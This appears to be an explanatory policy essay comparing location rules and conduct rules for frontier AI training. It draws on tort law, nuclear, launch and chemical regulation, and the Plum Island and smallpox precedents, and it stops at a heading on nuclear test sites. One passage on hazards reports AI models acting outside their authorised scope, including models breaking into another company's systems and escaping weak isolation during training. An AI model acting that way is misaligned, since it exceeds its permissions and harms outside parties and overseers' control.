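# Whether frontier AI training should be confined to designated facilities, and how that differs from regulating training conduct

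## Frontier training and the two kinds of rule

When a company plans to train an AI model larger than any it has built before, a legislature that wants to limit the danger can regulate what the company does during training, where the training happens, or both. For example, it could require the company to test the model every few weeks, which is a rule about conduct, or allow such training only in listed buildings, which is a rule about location. Governments have long applied both kinds of rule to hazardous work, such as operating reactors and handling dangerous pathogens. For AI, nearly everything legislators have passed or drafted so far regulates the developer's conduct.

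Frontier AI training means producing or substantially improving the most capable general-purpose AI models. The term covers the later stages of training as well as the first. These stages need sites of very different sizes, which matters for any rule about where training may happen.

### What a training run consists of

A frontier AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and training is the process that finds useful values for them. The developer gathers data, mostly text and code, and cuts it into short pieces called tokens. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, thousands of specialised chips process trillions of tokens in batches over weeks or months. The model predicts each next token, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour and a good part of its skill. Much of this stage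 is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program, and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to success.

During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the current weights, so that a hardware failure does not erase all the progress. A checkpoint is a working but unfinished model, so the developer can test what it can do and whether it does things it should not. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, less than an ordinary hard drive holds, so someone could carry the model out in a coat pocket even though the training site draws as much power as a city.

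Pre-training is the stage that most needs a large site. All the chips work on one set of weights and exchange corrections at every step, so developers usually place them close together and connect them with very fast links. Distributed training, which splits a run between sites, reduces the need for this. Reinforcement learning can also use a great many chips, but in much of the work, copies of the model attempt tasks, and those copies have less need to communicate. An evaluation or a modest adjustment to a finished model may need only a few servers.

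Developers run experiments before they start a long training run. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the AI developer Anthropic, says that a company wants to know its method works before it commits months of computing to it. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI hardware and models, cites an earlier estimate that most of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to research and experiments, and only the remainder to final training runs. A law that applied only to final runs would not cover most of that computing.

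The usual measure of a run is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes Epoch AI's data, counts pre-training and later fine-tuning together. When a developer does not publish the total, analysts either multiply the number of chips by their speed and running time, or work it out from the size of the model and its data. A common rule of thumb for pre-training is six operations per weight per token:

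training FLOP ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

Training a model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^25 FLOP if the model uses a trillion weights for every token. Training compute estimates that Our World in Data labels "confident" may be off by a factor of three either way, and "speculative" ones by a factor of about 31.

A compute threshold is an amount of training FLOP above which a legal duty applies. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield (2024) explained the reasoning behind it. Governments often learn what a model can do only after the developer has trained or even released it, but the planned amount of compute is known before training, so it can serve as a proxy for the danger. Belfield described 10^26 FLOP as the emerging standard and expected the figure to rise over time so that it would cover only a few systems.

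### The present scale

The largest sites now draw about a gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives estimates for November 2026 of 1,037 megawatts at New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic; 946 at Colossus 2, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI; and 824 at the Stargate site in Abilene, which OpenAI uses. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. About four in five of these estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top three could easily be wrong, but their general size is not in doubt.

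The H100-equivalent, which is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, is more useful for comparing clusters with different chips. Epoch AI finds that the record for a single site, on this measure, has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In late May 2026 the record was about 760,000 H100-equivalents, at Meta's Prometheus site.

Figures for training runs are much poorer. The largest run with a public estimate is Grok 4, from Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI), at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) listed Grok 4 as the largest in September 2025, and Epoch AI still did a year later, although it estimates that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Secrecy is part of the reason no larger estimate has appeared. Epoch AI's figure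 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26, is labelled "speculative" and rests largely on comparisons with other models. But pre-training may also have grown more slowly for a while. Transformer describes companies putting their computing into experiments and better methods, and notes that Grok 4 was not clearly better than smaller rivals. Both explanations are probably partly right, and 5 × 10^26 is best read as a minimum for the largest run to date.

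An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. If a run achieves 40 per cent of that, a site with 760,000 H100-equivalents could repeat the Grok 4 run in about 19 days, and would pass 10^26 FLOP in about four days. At the same rate, about 32,000 such chips would pass 10^26 FLOP in three months, and Epoch AI's list contains dozens of sites larger than that. A location rule with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would therefore affect at least dozens of sites. It would also affect a growing number of models. The first model that Epoch AI estimated above 10^26 FLOP was Grok-3, in February 2025, and it extrapolates to around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

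A single site can also host many training runs. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site at the time could complete more than 20 runs a month the size of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The same buildings also serve customers. OpenAI's computing in 2025 was split about evenly between research and development and running its products. The term "one site" also needs a definition. Epoch AI treats buildings as one data centre if they share an owner or operator and are near each other (less than 10 km apart, as a rule of thumb), whether or not a network joins them. That works well for a database, but a statute that made it a crime to train in the wrong place would need a firmer definition.

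Few organisations work at this scale. Epoch AI estimated that in December 2025 the computing available to five leading developers ranged from about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at OpenAI to about 0.6 million at SpaceXAI, with Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta in between. The five are Epoch AI's selection rather than a complete list. Epoch AI estimates that together they probably used less than half of the world's AI computing, so other users have much of the capable hardware. Ownership is more concentrated, with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle holding around 71 per cent of the world total. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the computing they use, so a rule about facilities would partly regulate the companies they rent from.

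### Conduct rules and location rules

A conduct rule governs how someone carries out an activity, wherever they do it. For example, a conduct rule for AI could require developers to test, before and after each stage of a training run above 10^26 FLOP, whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

A location rule governs where the activity may happen, and it can take three forms. An approved-site rule allows the activity at any facility that an authority has certified against a standard. For example, it might let developers train above the threshold in any data centre that has passed a government security inspection. A named-site rule allows the activity only at particular facilities chosen by a law, treaty or authority, such as two national laboratories. A siting rule bans the activity in certain places and allows it everywhere else, as in a ban on training centres within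 five kilometres of a town. A designated facility is one where an approved-site or named-site rule permits the activity, so a siting rule does not create designated facilities.

Suppose a developer builds a new data centre with every protection anyone could ask for. Under a conduct rule, it can start training as soon as the chips work. Under an approved-site rule, it must wait for a certificate, which it can expect to get because the building meets the standard. Under a named-site rule, training there is unlawful until the state adds the site to its list, however well protected the building is. Under a siting rule, whether the developer can train there depends only on the data centre's location.

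The approved-site rule lies between the other two serious candidates, conduct rules alone and named sites, and people on both sides of the argument tend to misdescribe it. A certificate would confirm that a site has guards on the doors, vetted staff, encrypted weights, a network with no route to the internet, and logs that an inspector can read. A statute could impose each of these as an ordinary conduct duty without mentioning buildings. The approved-site rule attaches the same requirements to a building and has somebody check them before training begins. The duty may then fall on the owner of the data centre as well as on the developer, and a developer that meets every requirement in an uncertified building still breaks the law. However, anyone may apply for a certificate, and the state does not choose the sites itself.

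Some proposals are hard to classify as one kind of rule or the other. In October 2026, around 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked for frontier models to be kept, at first, on computers with no connection to outside networks, according to Reuters' *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. Although an air gap is a physical feature of a site, this is a conduct rule because a developer could create one at any site. Belfield suggests that regulators might one day approve particular training runs in advance, as they do rocket launches. Such approval applies to the run, and becomes a location rule only if it depends on the building.

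The American proposal *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) borrows from facility law more openly. It would have government agencies set hazard levels for AI, based on the Department of Energy's nuclear hazard categories and the biosafety levels for laboratories. The nuclear categories apply to facilities, whereas the AI levels would depend on how dangerous the model is and would determine the required safeguards. Setting these levels would not by itself make it illegal to train a model in an uncertified building, though a legislature could add that rule without changing much else.

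### The hazards at issue

Theft of model weights is the risk most obviously tied to the training facility, since a thief needs access to the building or its network. RAND, a research institute, grades protection on a scale from SL1 to SL5. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company yet met SL3, the level likely to stop criminal groups or insiders. That judgement is two years old, so it is weak evidence of how secure companies are today.

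Misuse is harm that someone does with the model's help. Biology causes the most worry at present. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are stepping up tests and access controls for fear that future models could help people create new viruses. Most misuse would come through access that the developer provides after release, so where the model was trained matters mainly when someone has stolen the weights.

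A model can also act outside its authorised scope while its developer is still training or testing it. OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and the scientists' letter cites other cases of models getting past weak isolation. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and did not sign the letter, regards such incidents as mainly engineering failures. Whether or not he is right, a model can do this only once it has tools to act with, and developers commonly supply those in reinforcement learning and evaluation. These steps need a giant site less than pre-training does, so a location rule that covered only giant pre-training sites could miss the behaviour that prompted it.

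### The law at the end of 2026

No jurisdiction appears to confine frontier training to designated facilities as of early December 2026. The evidence is best for the United States. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* noted in mid-October that Congress had yet to pass a federal AI law, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no consensus in December on what a bill should contain. The leading ideas on AP's list are all conduct rules: safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, incident reports, transparency duties and a "kill switch". The accord that AI companies signed with President Trump in September is voluntary.

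*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, has the fullest list of pending bills. As the firm summarises them, none would specify where training must happen. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a developer's work in an emergency. Another bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced development everywhere until a new federal agency exists. The firm also counts more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres that voters passed in November. These may be the closest American measures to a siting rule, but they restrict data centres regardless of what runs inside them.

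Three states, California, New York and Illinois, have frontier AI laws. In the summer of 2026, *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), complained that no existing law or proposal required a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk. A certification scheme for training sites would impose roughly that requirement, at least for security, so the complaint is indirect evidence that no state has one. In June 2026, the Trump administration restricted the release of models, not where they are trained, in what ARI calls a de facto licensing scheme.

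The evidence for other countries is thinner. In 2024 Belfield reviewed frontier regulation in the United States, the European Union, China and the United Kingdom, and sorted the demands on companies into four groups: notice before a run, information about security, reports on large data centres and foreign cloud jobs, and the results of safety tests. None of these requires training to take place at a particular site. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters in October 2026 that the bloc's AI Act was sufficient for the risk of rogue systems, which gives no sign that the EU is planning a location rule. An unpublished instruction to a developer in China would not appear in a review of statutes. Export controls on chips affect where training can happen, because they limit which countries can assemble a large cluster, but a developer that already has the chips may train wherever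 it keeps them.

Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, expect that US states may legislate faster than Congress, after an election in which Democrats took full control of six more state governments and many candidates promised to act on data centres.

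## How law separates the manner of an activity from its location

Courts and regulators have long asked separately whether the people running a hazardous activity take enough care and whether the activity belongs in its location. A satisfactory answer to one question seldom settles the other. The reasons for separating these questions are clearest in tort law, which governs when someone who causes harm must pay for it, because judges have had to explain their decisions case by case.

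### Care and place in accident law

Most accident law is based on negligence: a person who causes harm pays for it only if they failed to take reasonable care. For a few activities, such as blasting with dynamite, American courts impose strict liability instead, and the person pays however careful they were. To decide which activities qualify as "abnormally dangerous", many courts have used section 520 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. This is a summary of the case law that the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published in 1977. A court following it weighs six factors:

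- how high the risk of harm is;
- how great the harm is likely to be;
- whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk;
- how uncommon the activity is;
- whether the activity is inappropriate to the place;
- whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

Care and place are therefore separate items on the list, and a court can find that an activity fails on either.

Location was part of the doctrine of strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities from early on. The doctrine grew out of *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), in which English judges held mill owners liable after their reservoir flooded a neighbour's coal mine. Later English courts limited the rule to uses of land that were unusual for their surroundings. *Strict Liability for Abnormally Dangerous Activity*, Boston's 1999 survey, describes how William Prosser, who led the second Restatement, tried in a 1958 draft to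 require an unsuitable location in every case. He pointed out that courts treat explosives in the middle of a desert differently from explosives in a city. His advisers objected that nuclear fission is dangerous wherever anyone does it. Prosser gave way, and location became one of six factors.

Some cases have still depended on location. In *Yommer v. McKenzie* (1969), Maryland's highest court held a filling station strictly liable for a petrol tank next to a family's well. The judges accepted that filling stations are not usually dangerous and objected only to where this tank was. Boston also reports a 1978 Alaskan case about 80,000 pounds of explosives stored on land that the federal government had designated for the purpose. The Alaska Supreme Court considered the location inappropriate because the population nearby had grown since the designation, and the official approval did not protect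 the owners from liability for what happened there.

But these cases are exceptions. Boston read about 100 decisions and found that the care factor nearly always determined the outcome. If reasonable care could reduce the risk to an acceptable level, the court refused to impose strict liability, and the victim had to prove negligence.

The 2010 final text of the Restatement (Third) no longer lists place as a factor. Under section 20, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. Simons (2009), in *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability*, considers this more straightforward than the old list, which he calls "spongy". Place still matters indirectly, since the same blast is a far greater risk in a suburb than in a desert. It is also part of the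 rationale for strict liability. Simons explains that courts and juries find it very hard to judge whether someone should have carried on an activity at all, or in that location, and that strict liability gives the person a reason to consider those questions themselves.

### The tank car at Blue Island

The choice between care and relocation arose directly in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a case American law students still read. In January 1979 the chemical company American Cyanamid loaded 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, a flammable and toxic liquid used in plastics and fibres, into a leased tank car in Louisiana and sent it by rail towards New Jersey. A week later, at the Blue Island yard just south of Chicago, workers saw liquid gushing from an outlet with a broken lid. About 4,000 gallons escaped, and some 3,000 residents had to leave their homes for a few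 hours. The state ordered the Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad, which ran the yard, to clean up the site, and the railroad sued Cyanamid for the cost of $981,022.75.

The trial court found for the railroad, largely because of the location. Sykes (2007), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence in Indiana Harbor*, explains that the court considered a location inappropriate if an accident there was likely to do substantially more harm than a similar accident elsewhere. A rail yard next to houses easily met that definition.

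The appeal court reversed the decision. In an opinion reprinted in Open Casebook's *Modern Strict Liability*, Judge Richard Posner wrote that strict liability is unnecessary when people can prevent an accident by being careful, because the threat of a negligence suit is enough to make them careful. But some accidents happen despite all reasonable care, and people can prevent those only by moving the activity, changing it or doing less of it. Strict liability encourages them to consider these options, because they have to pay even if they were careful. Posner's example is a case about a balloonist who came down by accident in a New York vegetable garden, where the crowd that rushed to help him trampled the crop. Nobody could land a balloon accurately in 1822, so more care would not have helped, but he could have flown somewhere less crowded.

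Posner thought the tank car differed from the balloon in two ways. Acrylonitrile does not corrode valves, so a well-maintained car would hardly ever leak, and this one leaked because somebody had been careless. Rerouting the traffic was also unrealistic because American railway lines meet in cities, and Chicago's yards handled the third-highest volume of hazardous freight in the country. A detour would often be longer or use worse track, which could increase the expected harm by making accidents more likely, even if each one did less damage.

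He also doubted that Cyanamid was the right company to put pressure on, since a manufacturer is unlikely to study railways closely enough to choose the safest route. He even suggested that the houses might be in the wrong place, and compared living there to building a home between the runways at O'Hare airport.

Sykes agrees with the result but not with the Restatement's criteria, which he thinks modern economics has undermined. He would have preferred to dismiss the claim on the ground that the railroad had assumed the risk. Simons notes that the drafters of the third Restatement criticised Posner for leaving out fairness arguments, such as the view that a company should pay when it exposes its neighbours to a danger they do not impose on it. Neither criticism affects the distinction between care and relocation, which concerns how accidents happen rather than who ought to pay.

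### Level of care and level of activity

Posner's opinion cites a 1980 article, *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, by the economist Steven Shavell. Shavell distinguished the level of care, such as how attentively someone drives, from the level of activity, such as how many miles they drive. Suppose that each unit of an activity costs x in precautions and causes expected harm h(x), which falls as precautions increase. The total cost to everyone of y units is

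y × (x + h(x))

Under a negligence rule, someone who takes the care that courts require pays only y × x, and the victims bear the rest. The person therefore has a reason to be careful but too little reason to do less of the activity. Courts could in theory correct this by ruling that a trip was not worth making, but they rarely have the information to do so. Under strict liability the person pays the whole amount, so they have a reason to adjust both their care and their level of activity. Posner and Simons both treat the choice of location as an activity-level decision.

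Shavell (2024) calls the common-usage condition in the third Restatement a serious policy mistake because it exempts all widespread dangerous activities from strict liability. He would make strict liability depend on dangerousness alone. The dispute would make little difference to frontier training, which would probably count as uncommon because few organisations carry it out.

An invented example shows why care and location need separate treatment. A firm stores explosives on the edge of a town, where an explosion would do $100 million of damage, compared with $30 million in a thinly populated valley. Without precautions, the chance of an explosion is 1 per cent a year at either site. Precautions costing $200,000 a year reduce it to 0.1 per cent, and no known precaution reduces it further. Storing the explosives in the valley would add $40,000 a year in transport costs.

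| Choice (thousands of dollars a year) | Precautions | Extra transport | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town, no precautions | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Town, full precautions | 200 | 0 | 100 | 300 |
| Valley, no precautions | 0 | 40 | 300 | 340 |
| Valley, full precautions | 200 | 40 | 30 | 270 |

The cheapest choice overall is to take precautions and also move. A firm liable only for negligence would take the precautions but stay in town, because it would not have to pay for the remaining $100,000 of expected harm. Under strict liability, it would bear the full $300,000 if it stayed and could save $30,000 by moving. A siting rule that banned explosives stores near towns would also make it move. Posner's objection to detours can also apply here. If the road to the valley were bad enough to raise the chance of an explosion to 0.4 per cent, the expected harm would be $120,000,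 which is more than in town.

Strict liability lets a firm choose where to operate and charges it for the harm it causes, so it is still not a location rule. In *Spano v. Perini* (1969, also in Open Casebook), contractors had set off 194 sticks of dynamite 125 feet from a garage in Brooklyn. New York's highest court held that blasters must pay for any damage they cause, however careful they are. The court added that the issue was who should bear the cost, not whether the blasting was lawful. But the threat of paying does not fully deter a company whose worst accident would cost far more than the company is worth. This is one reason governments regulate the most dangerous activities in advance, and there too they usually treat care and location as separate questions.

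### Reactors

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides both where a nuclear power station may be built and how it must operate. States have a say in whether a new plant is needed, but not in its radiation safety. The long-standing site criteria, in Part 100 of the NRC's regulations, cover the number of people nearby, earthquakes, geology, weather, water, and hazards such as airports and dams.

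The operator must control an exclusion area immediately around the reactor. A low population zone surrounds this area and must have few enough residents for the authorities to evacuate or shelter them. The nearest town of more than about 25,000 people must be at least one and a third times as far from the reactor as the zone's outer edge. If the zone extends three miles, the town must be at least four miles away.

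The rules limit radiation exposure rather than fixing the size of these areas in miles. The applicant calculates how much radioactive material would escape in a severe hypothetical accident, and must show that a person at the edge of the exclusion area would receive no more than 25 rem in any two-hour period. A better containment building can therefore justify a smaller area, so design and distance can partly substitute for each other.

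A company can settle the site issues first by applying for an early site permit. The permit lasts 10 to 20 years, and the company can get one before choosing a reactor design. To build and run a reactor, the company still needs either a construction permit followed by an operating licence, or a combined licence that covers both. At this point the NRC examines the design, the safety systems, the operator's competence, and the arrangements for security and emergencies. It normally treats the site issues as settled, but a good site does not compensate for a poor design. PSEG, a New Jersey utility, has held an early site permit since 2016 without building a reactor under it.

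A good design does not compensate for a bad site either. In 1964 Pacific Gas and Electric dropped its plan for a reactor at Bodega Head in California, close to the San Andreas fault, after staff at the NRC's predecessor concluded the site was unsuitable. A May 2025 executive order directed the NRC to revise its regulations, so some of the details above may have changed.

### Rockets

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues one licence for operating a launch site and another for launching, and different companies often hold them. Before a company can offer a spaceport to others, it must pass a review of the location, which requires showing that at least one type of rocket could fly safely from each launch point. That depends on the distance to the site boundary and the population under the flight path.

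The site licence does not authorise any launches. Each company that wants to launch from the spaceport needs its own licence, and the FAA reviews the rocket, its planned path, the system for ending a flight that goes wrong, and the company's procedures. The launch must not be expected to cause more than 0.0001 casualties among the public, or one casualty in 10,000 such launches. The expected number of casualties depends on both conduct and place, because it reflects how likely the rocket is to fail and how many people are where the debris would fall. A reliable rocket may therefore be allowed to use a route that is closed to an untried one.

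A company that launches only its own rockets from its own private site does not need a separate site licence, because the FAA considers the site when it decides on the launch licence. This saves the company some paperwork, but the location still has to be safe.

### Chemical plants

The European Union makes different parties responsible for how a hazardous plant operates and where it is located. Its Seveso III Directive of 2012 applies to sites that hold at least a set quantity of dangerous substances. For chlorine, the duties begin at 10 tonnes and become stricter at 25. The operator must take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents, and must write and implement a prevention policy. At the higher threshold, it must also run a full safety management system, submit a safety report and prepare an emergency plan. A national authority inspects the plant and must stop it from operating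 if its safety measures are seriously deficient.

Article 13 covers land-use planning and places the duty on governments instead of operators. Planning authorities must control where new plants go and what other people build near existing ones, so that appropriate distances remain between the plants and homes, public buildings and, as far as possible, major roads. The directive sets no figure for an appropriate distance. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice considered a developer's plan for a garden centre near a Merck chemical plant in Darmstadt. It ruled that the previous version of the directive required the authorities to take the distance into account but did not require them to refuse permission automatically.

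A plant must therefore be both well run and far enough from houses. Where an existing plant already has close neighbours and separation is no longer practical, the directive allows for the operator having to take additional technical measures so that the risk does not increase. The planning duty can also restrict the neighbours instead of the plant, a possibility Posner raised in his comparison to O'Hare.

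The Seveso planning duty is a siting rule. The early site permit and the launch site licence are closer to approved-site rules, since anyone may propose a location and the authority checks it against a standard. None of the three is a named-site rule, a type governments have reserved for a few hazards, such as live foot-and-mouth virus, which American law long confined to Plum Island, off the coast of New York.

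### Which reasons apply to AI

Location matters in these systems because the harm depends on distance, neighbours or terrain. Radioactive material and toxic gas thin out as they spread, debris falls under the flight path, and a fault line endangers only what stands near it. Moving the activity can therefore reduce the harm even if an accident remains just as likely. In the explosives example, moving helped only because it reduced the damage from $100 million to $30 million.

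Moving would hardly change the damage from the main hazards of frontier training. Thieves who copy a model's weights from a data centre in the desert get the same file as thieves who copy them in a city. A model that breaks into another company's computers over the internet can do so as easily from Nevada as from Manhattan. If the damage in the explosives example were $100 million in both places, the valley would cost $340,000 a year with full precautions, against $300,000 in town, so moving would waste money. Prosser's advisers said that fission was dangerous anywhere, but that description fits AI better than it fits reactors, which regulators do make safer by keeping them away from towns.

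Large data centres affect their neighbours through noise and demand for electricity and water. Data centres that only run finished models for customers can have the same effects, so these effects are a reason for planning rules on data centres in general, not for a special rule on training. The closest equivalent to physical distance in AI is an air gap, which disconnects computers from outside networks and does not depend on the site.

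Other reasons for a location rule have nothing to do with distance. Inspectors can visit ten buildings more often than a thousand, and if the law lists every permitted site, a large training cluster anywhere else is suspicious in itself. A few sites can also share the cost of security, including fences, vetted staff and closely watched network connections. An inspector's powers usually end at the national border, but that is a reason to keep training within a country rather than in a particular building. All of these reasons would apply just as well to a site in the middle of a city, so they support approved-site or named-site rules but not a siting rule.

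Posner's question about who can move the activity also applies when a developer rents computing power. The provider can control the doors and the network but may know little about the model, while the developer decides what to train and which tools the model gets.

Existing law also suggests that inspection does not require confinement. The NRC stations inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant, and under Seveso III the authorities normally visit higher-threshold sites at least once a year. Inspectors know where these sites are because operators must hold a licence or notify the authorities. A duty to register large training sites would provide the same information. The case for confining training therefore depends on whether fewer sites, or checks before training starts, would make inspection and guarding much more effective than registration combined with security duties that apply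 everywhere.

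## Hazards that law has confined to approved or named sites

For most dangerous work, governments rely on registration and duties of care. For a few hazards, including a cattle virus, smallpox, nuclear weapon tests, nerve agents and opium, they have also restricted where anyone may do the work. The reasons differ, and some of these restrictions have worked much better than others.

### Foot-and-mouth virus and Plum Island

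Foot-and-mouth disease affects cattle, pigs, sheep and other cloven-hoofed animals. It does not harm people, and most adult animals survive it, but no known animal disease is more infectious. *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories* (Kingsbury, 2008), testimony for Congress's audit office, the GAO, reports that about ten virus particles can infect a cow and that an infected pig breathes out 400 million a day. Governments usually respond to an outbreak by slaughtering every herd that may be infected. The United States has not had an outbreak since 1929.

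In 1948 Congress authorised laboratories to study foot-and-mouth disease but barred the live virus from "any part of the mainland of the United States". The ban, in section 113a of Title 21 of the U.S. Code, exempts coastal islands if deep-water shipping can pass between them and the mainland and no tunnel connects the two. The Secretary of Agriculture may also bring in the virus during an outbreak and, since 1958, has been allowed to carry it across the mainland in its original package. The government put its laboratory on Plum Island, 840 acres off the tip of Long Island. Section 113a does not name Plum Island, and any coastal island that met its conditions would be allowed. The virus was confined to one place only because nobody built a second laboratory.

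Staff on the island also had conduct rules. Anyone who had worked with infected animals had to stay away from livestock for at least five days, according to The Day's *Plum Island shutdown to be end of an era for biosecurity*. Even so, in September 1978 the virus escaped the laboratory and infected clean animals in a holding area elsewhere on the island. Investigators never established the exact route, but they suspected faulty air balance near the incinerator, neglected filters, or water seeping past a construction barrier. Kingsbury traced all the deficiencies to human error rather than inadequate technology. She also listed six incidents between 1971 and 2004 in which the virus infected the wrong animals inside the laboratory compound.

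The island did not prevent the 1978 escape, but the disease never reached a mainland farm. Kingsbury concluded that, in general, location does not help prevent a release but can help stop the disease spreading afterwards. In 2007 the virus escaped from the British laboratory at Pirbright, which has farms around it, and cattle nearby caught it. Two escapes are limited evidence, but a virus that travels on boots, tyres and the wind does have trouble crossing open water.

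Congress relaxed the ban in stages. From 1990 the Secretary could permit research anywhere on the mainland except Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, if the research was necessary and in the public interest. In 2008 Congress ordered the Secretary to issue such a permit to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which by then owned Plum Island, for a laboratory to replace the one there. Only one facility may hold this permit, and it lapses if the Secretary finds that the laboratory is breaking the federal rules on dangerous pathogens. The law had first limited the research to a class of islands, but it now allowed a single facility almost anywhere and made permission depend on the conduct of the people working there. DHS chose a site in Manhattan, Kansas, which is in cattle country.

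Kingsbury had told Congress in May 2008 that DHS had no study showing mainland work would be safe. The department relied on a contractor's 2002 report on whether such work was technically feasible, which is an easier question because it leaves out how often people make mistakes. The report had not examined past accidents, although Kingsbury could list 14 known or suspected releases from laboratories worldwide since 1960. Denmark and Germany, which also had ageing island laboratories, had decided to stay on their islands. Australia paid foreign laboratories to do its live-virus work. Canada kept the virus in downtown Winnipeg, which was a sensible site for this hazard because few cattle live there, though a city centre would be a terrible place for a reactor. GAO's *Biological Research* (2009) repeated the criticism that DHS had not properly described the difference in risk between island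 and mainland. The veterinary news outlet dvm360 reported that DHS stood by its choice of Kansas.

The attempts to measure that risk went badly. In the National Research Council's *Evaluation of a Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2010), a committee drew from DHS's own analysis a chance of nearly 70 per cent that, over the laboratory's 50-year life, an escape would cause an infection outside. The cost would be $9 billion to $50 billion, and the committee thought the true risk could be higher. DHS tried again, and its new estimate was 0.11 per cent over 50 years. If the risk is the same every year, call it p, the risk over the whole period is

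1 − (1 − p)^50

so the first figure implies about one chance in 42 each year and the second one in 46,000. The second figure is about a thousand times smaller, and it counts releases, whereas the first counts only releases that lead to an outbreak.

Better building plans may explain some of the fall in estimated risk, but the National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012) rejected the rest. DHS had assumed that its workers would make several times fewer mistakes than similar workers elsewhere, treated linked failures as independent, and multiplied together several optimistic inputs. If three such inputs are each ten times too low, the result is a thousand times too low. The evaluation judged that DHS had overstated the danger from earthquakes and tornadoes but underestimated the overall risk. It offered no figure of its own, so Congress went ahead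 without a credible estimate of the risk of moving.

Relying on one site has also proved risky. In 2008 DHS expected the new laboratory to cost about $451 million to build and to open in 2014. According to the USDA Office of Inspector General's *Suitability of the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility's Design* (2026), it cost $1.25 billion, and DHS reported finishing it in 2022, but it was not fit for work with dangerous pathogens. The agreement transferring the building to USDA did not specify whether DHS had to deliver one that met federal pathogen rules. A contractor's list of defects included 16 that could make the building fail its federal inspection, including problems with room seals and air pressure.

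Meanwhile, Plum Island was closing. The Inspector General says research there stopped in 2025, but the Kansas laboratory's director, quoted in Boyer's *Animal Disease Lab Move, Federal Crop Insurance Changes*, says it stopped in March. *Build-out continues on state-of-the-art animal disease lab* (Thierry, 2026) reported that the move was still under way in August. The Kansas laboratory does not expect permission to handle the virus until spring 2027, and the department has a backup site for urgent work.

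### Smallpox and its two repositories

Smallpox is a clearer case of a named-site rule. In the mid-1970s more than 70 laboratories held variola, the smallpox virus. The World Health Organization (WHO), which was close to eradicating the disease, asked them to destroy their samples or hand them over. Then in 1978 Janet Parker, a photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham, caught the disease and died, almost a year after the last natural case. Most of the remaining laboratories gave up their stocks soon afterwards. Since 1984 WHO has recognised only two repositories, one at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and one in Russia, which moved from Moscow to the Vector institute near Novosibirsk in 1994.

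The World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, set up this arrangement through resolutions, which are non-binding recommendations. National law gives them force. In the United States, unauthorised possession of the virus carries at least 25 years in prison. The two repositories must also follow rules on conduct. Staff work at the highest level of containment, a WHO committee reviews research with the live virus, and WHO inspectors visit about every two years. The Assembly has repeatedly considered having the stocks destroyed but has put it off each time.

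No escape from either repository is publicly known, but the rule has had other problems. In 2014, government scientists clearing out a storeroom in Maryland found six forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s, two of which held virus that could still grow. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme who later moved to the United States, claimed that the Soviet Union produced smallpox by the tonne as a weapon while it hosted a repository. If he was right, the rule did little to restrain a government that was supposed to enforce it.

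Synthesis may be the more lasting problem. In 2018 a team at the University of Alberta described building horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA ordered from a company. A laboratory with the right skills may therefore no longer need a sample of smallpox. WHO forbids every institution except the two repositories to hold more than 20 per cent of the smallpox genome, but anyone can download the genome's sequence, and rules about where physical material is stored do not cover it.

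### Nuclear test sites

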